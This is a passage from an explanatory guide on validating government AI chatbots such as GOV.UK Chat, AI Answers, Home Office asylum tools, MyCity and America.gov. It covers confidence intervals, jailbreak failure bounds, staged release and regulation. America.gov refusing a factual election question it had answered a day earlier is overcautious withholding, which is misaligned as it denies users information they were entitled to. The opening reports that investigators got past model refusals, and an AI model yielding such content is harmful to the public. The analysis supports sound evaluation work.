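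These were general-purpose products. A government chatbot has a narrower purpose, which probably helps. An off-topic guardrail can block a request for an attack plan even if it doesn't detect the danger, and GOV.UK Chat's instructions limit it to GOV.UK content. But a government that buys a model from one of these suppliers can't assume that the model's own refusals will stop a determined user. In a separate briefing, GAO notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

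A team therefore also has to plan for attacks that succeed. It can watch for users whose requests are repeatedly refused, limit conversation length as AI Answers does, and act quickly when something gets through. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

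All four companies said they had strengthened or were improving their safeguards. OpenAI tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the requests behind 325 of the responses GAO had reviewed, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. GAO didn't independently verify this result. It is encouraging as a regression test, but the investigators had written those requests in response to an older model's refusals, so the test couldn't show what they would have tried after seeing the newer model's refusals.

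## What do the test results prove?

Graders have read only a small share of these systems' answers, so a score such as GOV.UK Chat's 90% is an estimate of how the system does on questions nobody graded. Another sample of questions would have given a slightly different score.

### The margin of error on an accuracy score

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the 95% confidence interval. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ graded answers is accurate, the interval is

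$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's score and the true accuracy. If a team drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

In the GOV.UK app pilot, reviewers checked the answers to 1,338 questions. If the 90% score came from that sample, its margin of error is 1.6 points either way. The Government Digital Service doesn't say that it did, and describes the 90% only as its latest figure across all topics. The table applies the formula to this score and three other published figures.

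| Published figure | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, accuracy of 90% | 1,338 answers, if this was the sample | 88.4% to 91.6% |
| AI Answers, second trial, accuracy of 95% | 994 answers | 93.6% to 96.4% |
| AI Answers, third trial, accuracy of 96.7% | 1,155 answers | 95.7% to 97.7% |
| GOV.UK Chat, 73% of app users found it useful | 45 survey responses | 60% to 86% |

These intervals account only for chance in which questions were sampled, and they assume that each graded answer is independent. Test questions often come in groups. If a team writes 25 questions from each of 40 web pages, one badly written page can spoil many answers at once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of questions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results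 within a group. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.9 percentage points to 3.4.

The correction can be larger in practice. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The British app pilot is probably less affected, because its 1,338 questions came from up to 641 people, or about two each if everyone contributed.

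Grading mistakes add uncertainty that the formula ignores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the British score, its margin would be 2.7 to 4 points.

### Did the Canadian system improve?

AI Answers scored 95% in its second trial and 96.7% in its third. To judge whether chance could explain the rise, one divides the difference by its standard error, which combines the errors of both scores:

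$$z = \frac{0.967 - 0.95}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.95 \times 0.05}{994} + \dfrac{0.967 \times 0.033}{1155}}} = \frac{0.017}{0.00868} \approx 1.96$$

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true accuracy were the same in both trials, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The difference here is 1.958 standard errors before rounding, just below the threshold.

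The Canada.ca Experience Office rounded the second trial's score to a whole number, and whether the gap is significant depends on the unrounded score. At 94.6%, the gap is 2.4 standard errors and clearly significant, but at 95.4% it is only 1.5 standard errors.

An LLM judge also graded 174 of the answers in the third trial. If it passed all of them, experts passed about 96.1% of the rest, and the rise shrinks to 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Even a statistically significant rise wouldn't show that the system had improved, because the invitations in the third trial appeared on different pages and drew different questions. The team could run the older version on the newer questions to find out whether a rise came from the system or the questions.

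### What 508 failed jailbreaks show

The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat over its two public pilots, and reports that the guardrails stopped every one. With no successes, the formula for the interval gives a margin of zero, as if a jailbreak were impossible. It's more useful to ask how high the true success rate could be before 508 failures in a row became implausible. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

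$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

All 508 attempts failed. By the rule of three, a standard statistical approximation, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/508, or about one in 170 (0.6%). If the true rate were one in a thousand, there would still be about a 60% chance that all 508 attempts would fail. Kaur calculates that a team would need almost 3,000 failed attempts to rule out a rate that high with the same confidence.

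The 0.6% limit holds only if the attempts were independent, the team noticed every success, and future attackers resemble past ones.

The attempts were probably not independent, because someone who gets a refusal often rewords the request and tries again. Kaur argues that such a campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the previous reply. The Government Digital Service doesn't report how many people made the 508 attempts. If 40 people each ran one campaign, the test had 40 trials, and up to 7% of similar campaigns could succeed.

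The team also changed the system between the pilots, so the attempts span more than one version. If the attempts were spread in proportion to the questions, about 51 would fall in the app pilot, and the upper limit for the version tested there would be nearly 6%.

The team may also have missed some successful attacks, because a count of flagged questions leaves out any attack that fooled the jailbreak check. Of the 26,508 questions the pilots produced, 26,000 were not flagged. Suppose reviewers read 1,300 of these at random and found no successful attacks. By the rule of three, up to 0.23% of the 26,000, or 60 questions, could be successful attacks. If all 60 were, the guardrails would have failed in more than a tenth of all attempts.

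The attackers have probably changed too. The Government Digital Service recruited its pilot users, whereas anyone with the app can now try a jailbreak they have read about online. Kaur points out that a clean result on one population of prompts gives no upper limit for the failure rate in another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. According to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 record, the AI Security Institute and a separate IT security check both found the chatbot resilient, but both results came with a warning that nobody could guarantee every jailbreak would fail.

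### How repeated testing inflates a score

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems whose developers have tuned them to pass the test. Developers can do this without being dishonest. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 200 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner therefore scores about 94%, although it is no better than the others.

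Real versions of a chatbot make many of the same errors because they share documents and often a base model. If their scores have a correlation of $r$, the inflation in the best score is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-r}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 4 points to 2, and the top-scoring version gets about 92%. A larger test also reduces the inflation, to only about 1.3 points on 2,000 questions even if the errors are independent.

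A team that rewrites the prompt to correct failed answers can inflate its score further, since each change fits those particular questions. The Government Digital Service hasn't published how many versions it tried on its test questions, or whether the 90% came from questions the developers had never used. If the score came from the app pilot, this inflation is probably small, because the developers couldn't have tuned that version to questions users hadn't yet asked.

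The simplest protection is a held-out set of questions that the team uses once, after it has chosen the final version. If the team changes the system because of the result, those questions become development questions and the team needs new ones. A pilot supplies new questions every day, but experts still have to grade the answers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to use one held-out set many times. The developers never see the held-out questions or the exact score on them. They submit each version to a program, which compares its score on the development questions with its score on the held-out ones. If the two scores are close, the program reports only that; otherwise, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Each report reveals so little about the held-out questions that the developers can't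 easily tune the system to them.

If the program returns only yes or no and the developers consult it ten times, there are at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sequences of replies. Suppose the held-out score for any fixed version has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly misleading. Even if the developers choose each version based on previous replies, the chance that the final version's score is badly misleading is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

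The protection runs out if the developers submit too many versions that fit only the development questions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this limit and proposes an alternative that gives only a yes or no. Both methods suit large data sets better than a few hundred expert-graded answers, where the added noise could easily hide a real improvement.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

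If two versions answer the same questions, a team can compare them question by question. This removes much of the chance variation, because a hard question is usually hard for both. In an invented example, the old version gets 450 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 465.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 440 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 25 |

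The improvement is 3 points. If the team treated the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{500} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{500}} = 0.0176$$

The 95% interval would run from −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the new version might be no better. The paired calculation uses only the 35 questions on which the versions differ:

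$$\sqrt{\frac{(25 + 10)/500 - 0.03^2}{500}} = 0.0118$$

The interval is now 0.7 to 5.3 points, which is good evidence of an improvement. The team would need more than twice as many questions for each version to get an interval that narrow from separate sets.

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on two runs. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, though this can't make up for having too few questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* checks the whole method by comparing two samples from the same model. If a team's test finds a difference between two such samples, something is wrong with the test.

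When a government compares many models, some gaps between their scores will look statistically significant by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. A government that chooses a model because it ranks one place higher may be relying on a gap that is due to chance.

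LBC reports that Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, called GOV.UK Chat "much more accurate than the human context". A paired test could also check this claim by having call-centre staff and the chatbot answer the same questions, with experts grading the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The Government Digital Service's account of the pilots contains no such comparison.

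### What an average hides

An overall score weights every question equally, whether an error wastes a minute of someone's time or loses them a year's childcare support. In the following invented sample of 1,000 questions, overall accuracy is 90%.

| Topic | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Average loss per wrong answer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 400 | 93% | 28 | £10 | £280 |
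| Tax | 300 | 90% | 30 | £40 | £1,200 |
| Benefits | 260 | 90% | 26 | £50 | £1,300 |
| Childcare near the income limit | 40 | 60% | 16 | £2,000 | £32,000 |
| All topics | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | £348 | £34,780 |

The rare childcare questions make up 4% of the sample but account for 92% of the loss. Suppose one change would raise accuracy on driving questions to 97%, and another would raise accuracy on these childcare questions to 80%. The driving change would prevent 16 errors and add 1.6 points to the overall score, but save only £160. The childcare change would prevent eight errors, add 0.8 points and save £16,000.

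Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, express the same idea as an expected loss:

$$L = \sum_i \hat{p}_i C_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of responses of type $i$ and $C_i$ is the cost of such a response. In the example, $L$ is about £35 per question. The costs are hard to estimate, but even rough estimates can change a team's priorities. A more serious weakness is that the sum omits any error absent from the sample, however costly it would be.

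Rare topics therefore need more test questions than their share of the traffic would provide. With only 40 childcare questions, the 60% accuracy score has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. With 400 questions, the margin is about 5 points. When the team calculates the overall score, it can weight each topic by its share of the traffic.

The tax expert Dan Neidle's test of GOV.UK Chat shows how an average can differ from particular cases. LBC reports that, besides the childcare question, where the chatbot denied any income limit, Neidle asked about tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot said it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this answer "stupid" because the tax doesn't apply to a MacBook. He chose his own questions, so his results don't disprove the 90% figure. But that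 figure is an average, and the Government Digital Service hasn't published accuracy by topic, so readers can't tell from it how often the chatbot misleads parents who earn close to £100,000.

### Pilot users and later users

A pilot's results apply to later users only if the two groups ask similar questions in similar ways. The Government Digital Service reached its 641 app testers through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unreleased apps, so they all used Apple devices. The app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot became available, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Many of those users have Android phones. People who volunteer to test unfinished software are probably also more comfortable with technology than most.

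Some later users can't check answers as easily as the testers could. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* describes faults listed in the app's accessibility statement of March 2026, including that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard couldn't select individual links in the chatbot's responses. Advice to check the source protects these users less, so the same wrong answer could do them more harm.

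The pilot's testers also used the chatbot more, asking about four questions each in four weeks, while the first 7,800 people to use it after its quiet opening asked about two each in seven weeks. Testers may have been exploring what it could do, and later users may have come with one real problem. The Government Digital Service says the chatbot performed as well after the opening as in the recent pilot, but it gives no score or number of graded answers.

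In Canada, the users selected themselves. Only 0.03% to 0.04% of visitors to the health pages in the third trial tried AI Answers, compared with as many as 2% on the contact page. A banner inviting people to try it got 201 clicks from 9,971 visits at the bottom of the contact page, and 71 from 8,772 at the top. The Canadian team thinks people are more willing to try the tool after scanning the page. If so, the bottom banner may attract people whose question the page didn't answer, and their questions could be harder than average.

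A team can partly estimate how a new population would change the results by adjusting each topic's weight. Suppose that after launch the childcare questions in the invented table rise from 4% to 10% of all questions, the other topics shrink in proportion, and accuracy within each topic stays the same. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to about 88%, but the expected loss per question rises from £35 to £83. This calculation doesn't account for people who phrase the same question differently or leave out facts that a tester would have included.

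To measure that, the team has to grade the answers to a random sample of the new users' questions, not only the answers that GOV.UK Chat's automated monitoring flags for staff review. Testing on the GOV.UK website is planned to begin later in 2026. The team will need a new sample then, because people who don't use the app will also be asking questions.

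## What must be shown before launch, and has it been enough?

A team that knows its system's accuracy and the margin of error around it still has to decide whether to let people rely on the answers. It can make this decision in stages, exposing more people to the system's mistakes at each one. Some governments also set conditions that certain systems must meet before use.

### Releasing a system in stages

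In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases beside the existing process, and nobody acts on its output. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses. A benefits office could have a model draft a reply to every letter while staff answer the letters as usual, then ask experts to compare the two. A bad draft wastes only staff time. But shadow mode can't show how people react to the output, such as whether an official would trust a wrong draft or a citizen would misread a correct one.

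| Stage | Who sees the output | What the team can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The team and its graders | How the system handles real cases | How people react to the output |
| Invited users | People who know that it is a trial | Whether people understand the answers and find them useful | The questions of people who don't volunteer |
| Unannounced public access | Anyone who comes across it | How it performs for ordinary users, on a small scale | Rare errors, and the attacks and criticism that publicity attracts |
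| Announced launch | Anyone | Rare errors and performance under heavy use | Errors that nobody notices |

GOV.UK Chat's unannounced stage lasted from 26 March to 14 May 2026. The Government Digital Service used these seven weeks to observe how people used the chatbot, check that its safety measures worked and look for improvements. About 1.4% of the app's registered users, 7,800 people, tried it. They asked 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits. That is roughly 300 a day, few enough for staff to read a good share of them.

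A quiet launch limits how many people an error can harm, but those people face the same errors as later users. If the chatbot matched its published test results, answering 88% of the questions and getting 90% of those answers right, about 1,300 answers fell short of the team's standard. Many were probably incomplete in ways that did little harm. A serious error that happens once in 5,000 questions would have occurred about three times, and the team could easily have missed all three.

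Zhou also recommends that a team set stopping criteria before a limited release. For example, it could decide to withdraw a chatbot that reveals anyone's personal data or exceeds a fixed rate of serious errors. A team that sees the results before choosing its limits will be tempted to choose ones the system meets. The Government Digital Service's launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat doesn't mention any result that would have delayed the launch.

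This framework is one engineer's proposal, based on published guidance and experience with an assistant for clinical research software. Zhou doesn't measure whether systems released this way cause less harm.

### What three governments require before use

The United States, the European Union and Canada all have rules on what must happen before a public body relies on AI for certain purposes. None of these rules governs how a British department uses AI at home.

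The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies mainly to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to benefits. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

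Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency that can't see the supplier's code, model or data can query the service and study the outputs, or give the supplier test data to run and return the results. The agency also has to write an impact assessment that compares the AI with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews this assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

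US pilots are exempt from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. A pilot can therefore affect real claimants before the agency has completed every test required for full deployment. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must then publish a summary of the waiver and its justification.

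Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system before it goes into service, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum claims, although a system that does only narrow or preparatory work may be exempt.

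These European duties do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records that on 29 June 2026 the Council adopted an amending law with fixed application dates. Under that law, the duties for uses such as benefits and asylum start in December 2027.

Canada's rules cover systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts as covered both summaries that help an officer determine eligibility and pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. It excludes a chatbot that directs a client to government websites. AI Answers composes answers as well as directing users to websites, but it probably falls outside the directive too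 because it doesn't help an official decide anything about the user. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which handles taxes, is not one of them because of its founding law.

A Canadian department must publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The assessment determines further requirements, such as expert review and human involvement. Before its latest amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to test for unintended bias. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding tests for accuracy and a record of when officials override the system. The government's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendment strengthened testing and monitoring.

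| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that summarises a case for an official | Covered if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | Covered in listed fields, unless the task is only preparatory | Covered |
| Chatbot that gives general public information | Probably not covered | Usually not high-risk | Probably not covered |
| Pilot on real cases | Exempt under conditions | Separate conditions for real-world tests | Covered if the output contributes to decisions |
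| Maximum error rate | None | None, but the provider has to set thresholds | None |

It would make little sense to set the same maximum error rate for a translation tool and a fraud detector. The European approach at least makes the provider commit to a number before testing. Without one, an agency could complete every required document for a system that makes too many mistakes. The testing duties in all three places would probably not cover chatbots such as GOV.UK Chat, although a wrong answer about childcare can cost a family a term's funding.

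### How low does the error rate need to be?

Human staff also make mistakes, so a government could launch a chatbot once it makes fewer errors than they do. But the harm also depends on how much each error costs and whether anyone corrects it in time. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong, people correct a share $c$ of those errors before they do harm, and each remaining error costs $C$ on average, the expected loss per question is

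$$L = e(1-c)C$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A telephone helpline and a chatbot each answer 1,000 questions, and each uncorrected error costs £50.

| | Wrong answers | Corrected in time | Errors left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline | 120 | 60 | 60 | £3,000 |
| Chatbot | 100 | 20 | 80 | £4,000 |
| Chatbot, if users check more often | 100 | 50 | 50 | £2,500 |

The chatbot makes fewer errors than the helpline, but at first it does more harm because users catch fewer of them. A helpline adviser might notice a misunderstanding during the call or ask a colleague, whereas a chatbot user has to open the source page and recognise that the answer doesn't match it. If more users did this, the chatbot would become safer than the helpline without any change to the model.

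The result can reverse again if the chatbot's remaining errors are more severe. If they cost £100 each because they tend to involve missing income limits, the loss in the last row rises to £5,000. A faulty prompt can also mislead everyone who asks the same question, while a badly informed adviser misleads only their own callers. But one correction to the prompt can help all of those people, and it takes less time than retraining a helpline's staff.

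Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have searched the website, asked a commercial chatbot or given up, so the helpline isn't always the right comparison. The team could ask a sample of users what they would have done and estimate the losses from each alternative.

Once a team has chosen a limit for the rate of serious errors, it can work out how much testing it needs. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 randomly chosen answers with no serious errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If graders find one serious error, it needs about 470 answers, and if they find two, about 630. The limit for a system that helps officials decide asylum claims would have to be much lower, which would require a much larger test.

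### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the UK interior ministry's trials of two tools meant to save officials time. One uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country. A misleading summary could contribute to refusing protection to someone in danger, so the stakes are far higher than for a public information chatbot.

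The Home Office tested the summary tool in two decision-making units for eight weeks in May and June 2024, with 60 officials using it and 15 working as usual. It ran a second eight-week test in September and October, with 45 officials using the tool and 15 working without it. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction, which implies that the review took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

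Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it meant the pilot tested the tool without its worst output. In a full roll-out without these specialists, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would reach officials with such faults. If officials noticed 80% of them, 18 would remain. If the specialists stayed, the Home Office would have to subtract their time from the 23 minutes, and its evaluation doesn't give how long their checks took.

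The Home Office also checked the quality of a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed in both groups. None of the failures were attributed to the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but even a complete check would have been fairly weak evidence. If reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and 90% had passed in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about seven percentage points, so the tool could have made decisions noticeably worse without the comparison showing it.

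Officials had the full transcript, so they could correct a bad summary. But to keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each point came from, which made checking slower. An official who saves time by reading the transcript less closely is also less likely to notice what the summary omitted. In 11 interviews, no official felt that a summary had influenced a decision. People often can't tell what has influenced them, so this is weak evidence that officials didn't rely on the tool too much.

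Of the 26 officials who answered the first survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people. Only six officials answered the second survey, so the evaluators excluded it.

Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that Foxglove, a British group that campaigns on public technology, called for a halt to the roll-out because the tool's errors were too frequent for decisions that can be life-or-death. The 9% figure is worrying, but the Home Office didn't measure how often an official who reads 50 pages without help misses or misremembers something important. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the summaries would add errors or prevent them. Shadow mode could provide it.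 Officials would decide cases as usual, and experts would then check the officials' notes and the unused summaries against the transcripts.

Applicants are poorly placed to correct mistakes. *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice from SOAS, a London university, says the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses these tools in their cases. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, argues that both tools write new text for the official to consider instead of only organising existing material, and that this could allow applicants to challenge decisions. But an applicant who doesn't know about the summary can hardly dispute it.

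The country-information tool has stronger links to its sources, because officials still have to open the full policy document. Its pilot in late 2024 compared 50 users with 30 other officials and found that the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. All asylum decision-makers can now use this tool, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, a critique by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The Home Office's *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question, states that the summary tool is not yet in operational use. The Home Office's evaluation recommends fixing the known limitations before any roll-out and repeating the evaluation on a larger scale afterwards.

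### What a tax expert found in GOV.UK Chat

Within days of GOV.UK Chat's official launch, Dan Neidle published criticisms of its answers, including a false claim that tax-free childcare has no income limit. According to LBC, the minister Ian Murray defended the chatbot as more accurate than people and "tested to essentially destruction". In his reported comments, he did not say whether the team had corrected the answers. The government also emphasised that the chatbot offers information, not guidance, but Neidle objected that it "gives the impression it provides advice". The two are hard to separate. When Neidle asked about childcare, the chatbot told him that he would still be eligible, which applied a rule to one person's income. A parent could easily act on that answer without thinking of it as advice.

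The team expected the chatbot to do well on childcare. In its launch announcement, the Government Digital Service listed support for new parents among the areas where testing had found the tool particularly helpful. An answer that omits the limit can still seem helpful to someone who doesn't know about it, so user satisfaction was a poor test for this fault.

Neidle's examples suggest that the validation phase lacked an inexpensive and useful test, though they don't prove that the launch was a mistake. The AI Security Institute had tried to make the system misbehave, but an expert in tax or benefits looks for different faults. Before the announcement, the team could have asked a dozen such experts to spend a day looking for ordinary questions that the system answered misleadingly. If this happened, the published accounts don't mention it. The quiet opening was unlikely to serve the same purpose,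 because outside experts don't test a tool they haven't heard of.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. The following spring, reporters from the non-profit newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY found that businesses could break the law by following its answers. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also gave wrong answers about the minimum wage and about whether landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

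The reporters chose their questions, so their findings don't give an error rate. But these were basic questions on subjects the chatbot was built to cover, and a test set of 50 common questions from business owners would probably have included several of them.

City officials had promoted the chatbot as a safe and thoughtful way to inform businesses. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that after the errors became public, the mayor's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of the online map service MapQuest, which had also improved with time. This would be a reasonable defence of a system still being validated, but the city was asking real businesses to rely on the answers, and it left the chatbot online while it looked for fixes.

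The city later improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning undermined the chatbot's purpose, because a business owner who asks whether a shop may refuse cash wants to know what the law requires.

In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. He put its cost at about half a million dollars, but The Markup reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February, the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

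The beta test had lasted more than two years, and the beta label hadn't protected anyone who followed a wrong answer. The decision to end it came after someone on the mayor's transition team read the reporters' articles and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, not from a stopping rule. If the city had set a fixed limit on serious errors, it could have withdrawn the chatbot in spring 2024, corrected it and tested it again.

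### America.gov and the election question

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal information and services. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that it runs at least partly on Google's Gemini. Joe Gebbia, the chief design officer of the government's National Design Studio, said it also uses Grok, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

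Users soon noticed that some answers contradicted the president. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that someone asked on the first day whether the 2020 election had widespread fraud. The chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". Asked the same question the next day, it responded, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still corrected another of Trump's claims that day, saying official price data did not show that inflation under President Biden was the highest on record.

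Nobody outside the project has established why the answer changed. Someone could have rewritten the system prompt, added a guardrail against political questions or changed how the system sorts them. The government could also have sent the question to a different model, or an unchanged system could have given answers that vary from run to run. Asking the question 50 times a day would help rule out chance, but only the system's records could show who changed what. The White House said that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information, which neither confirms nor denies a deliberate change.

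A rule against political commentary is reasonable for a government chatbot, and GOV.UK Chat has one too. But the question about fraud had a factual answer in official records, and the refusal withheld information that the chatbot had given a day earlier. If officials added the refusal on purpose, they may have wanted to keep a public service out of politics or to spare the president embarrassment, and users can't tell which from the refusal itself.

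This is a reason to control who can alter guardrails. A model's developers can correct most faults, but a change that stops the system from answering a factual question should need approval from someone outside the team and outside the political leadership. The government could also publish a dated log of these changes. An entry might read, "30 September: the system now declines questions about past elections. Approved by the head of digital services. Twelve of 400 test questions affected." Such an entry would reveal nothing useful to someone planning a jailbreak, so the security argument for keeping prompts secret doesn't apply to the log.

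Regression tests would also help. If the test set included factual questions on politically sensitive subjects, each with an answer from official records, a new guardrail that blocked those questions would fail the test. The team could still release the guardrail, but they would know that it blocked them.

### Which changes should reopen validation?

A public chatbot changes constantly and would be impossible to run if every edit required a full validation phase, so the rules are meant to separate important changes from routine ones. OMB defines a significant modification as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Canada's guide requires a new compliance check when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, uses it for a different service or changes the population it affects. It doesn't require one for security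 patches, regular maintenance, a move to another host or retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works.

These definitions are hard to apply because a team often can't know whether a change is significant until it has retested the system. A single sentence in a system prompt can alter thousands of answers. Zhou's more practical rule is to run the regression test automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the search method changes, and after any major update to the documents. The team can then use the results to decide whether it needs to do more.

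| Change after launch | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|
| A department corrects a page | Test questions on that subject |
| The team edits the prompt, the search or a guardrail | The full regression test, including harmless questions that the change might block |
| A new base model replaces the old one | The regression test, new held-out questions and red teaming, followed by shadow mode |
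| A new group of people gains access | A limited release, with expert grading of a random sample of their questions |
| The system gains a new function, such as taking applications | The whole validation phase, because the stakes have changed |

A new base model needs the most thorough technical tests, and shadow mode is useful again. The team sends each live question to both models but shows users only the old model's answer. If the answers differ in substance on 150 of 2,000 questions, experts can grade those 150 to see which model does better. They should also grade some of the matching answers, because both models may make the same mistake.

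The change planned for America.gov is larger than GOV.UK Chat's planned move to the website. Engadget reports that the government wants America.gov to handle tasks such as passport applications and enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, next year. OMB presumes a use of AI to be high-impact when it concerns people's ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits and the AI is a principal basis for the agency's decision or action. OMB's testing rules, which probably don't cover America.gov today, could therefore apply to it once it handles such tasks. Tests of how well it answers questions would show little about whether it can complete an application correctly.

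Small changes can also add up. If a team makes ten edits and each lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, no single comparison is likely to reveal a problem, but the system ends up three points worse. The team should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it launched.

The team should also keep the last good version ready in case an update fails. This may be impossible if the supplier has retired the old model, so the team has to start testing a replacement well before the retirement date. Otherwise, it may have to choose between using an untested model and closing the service.
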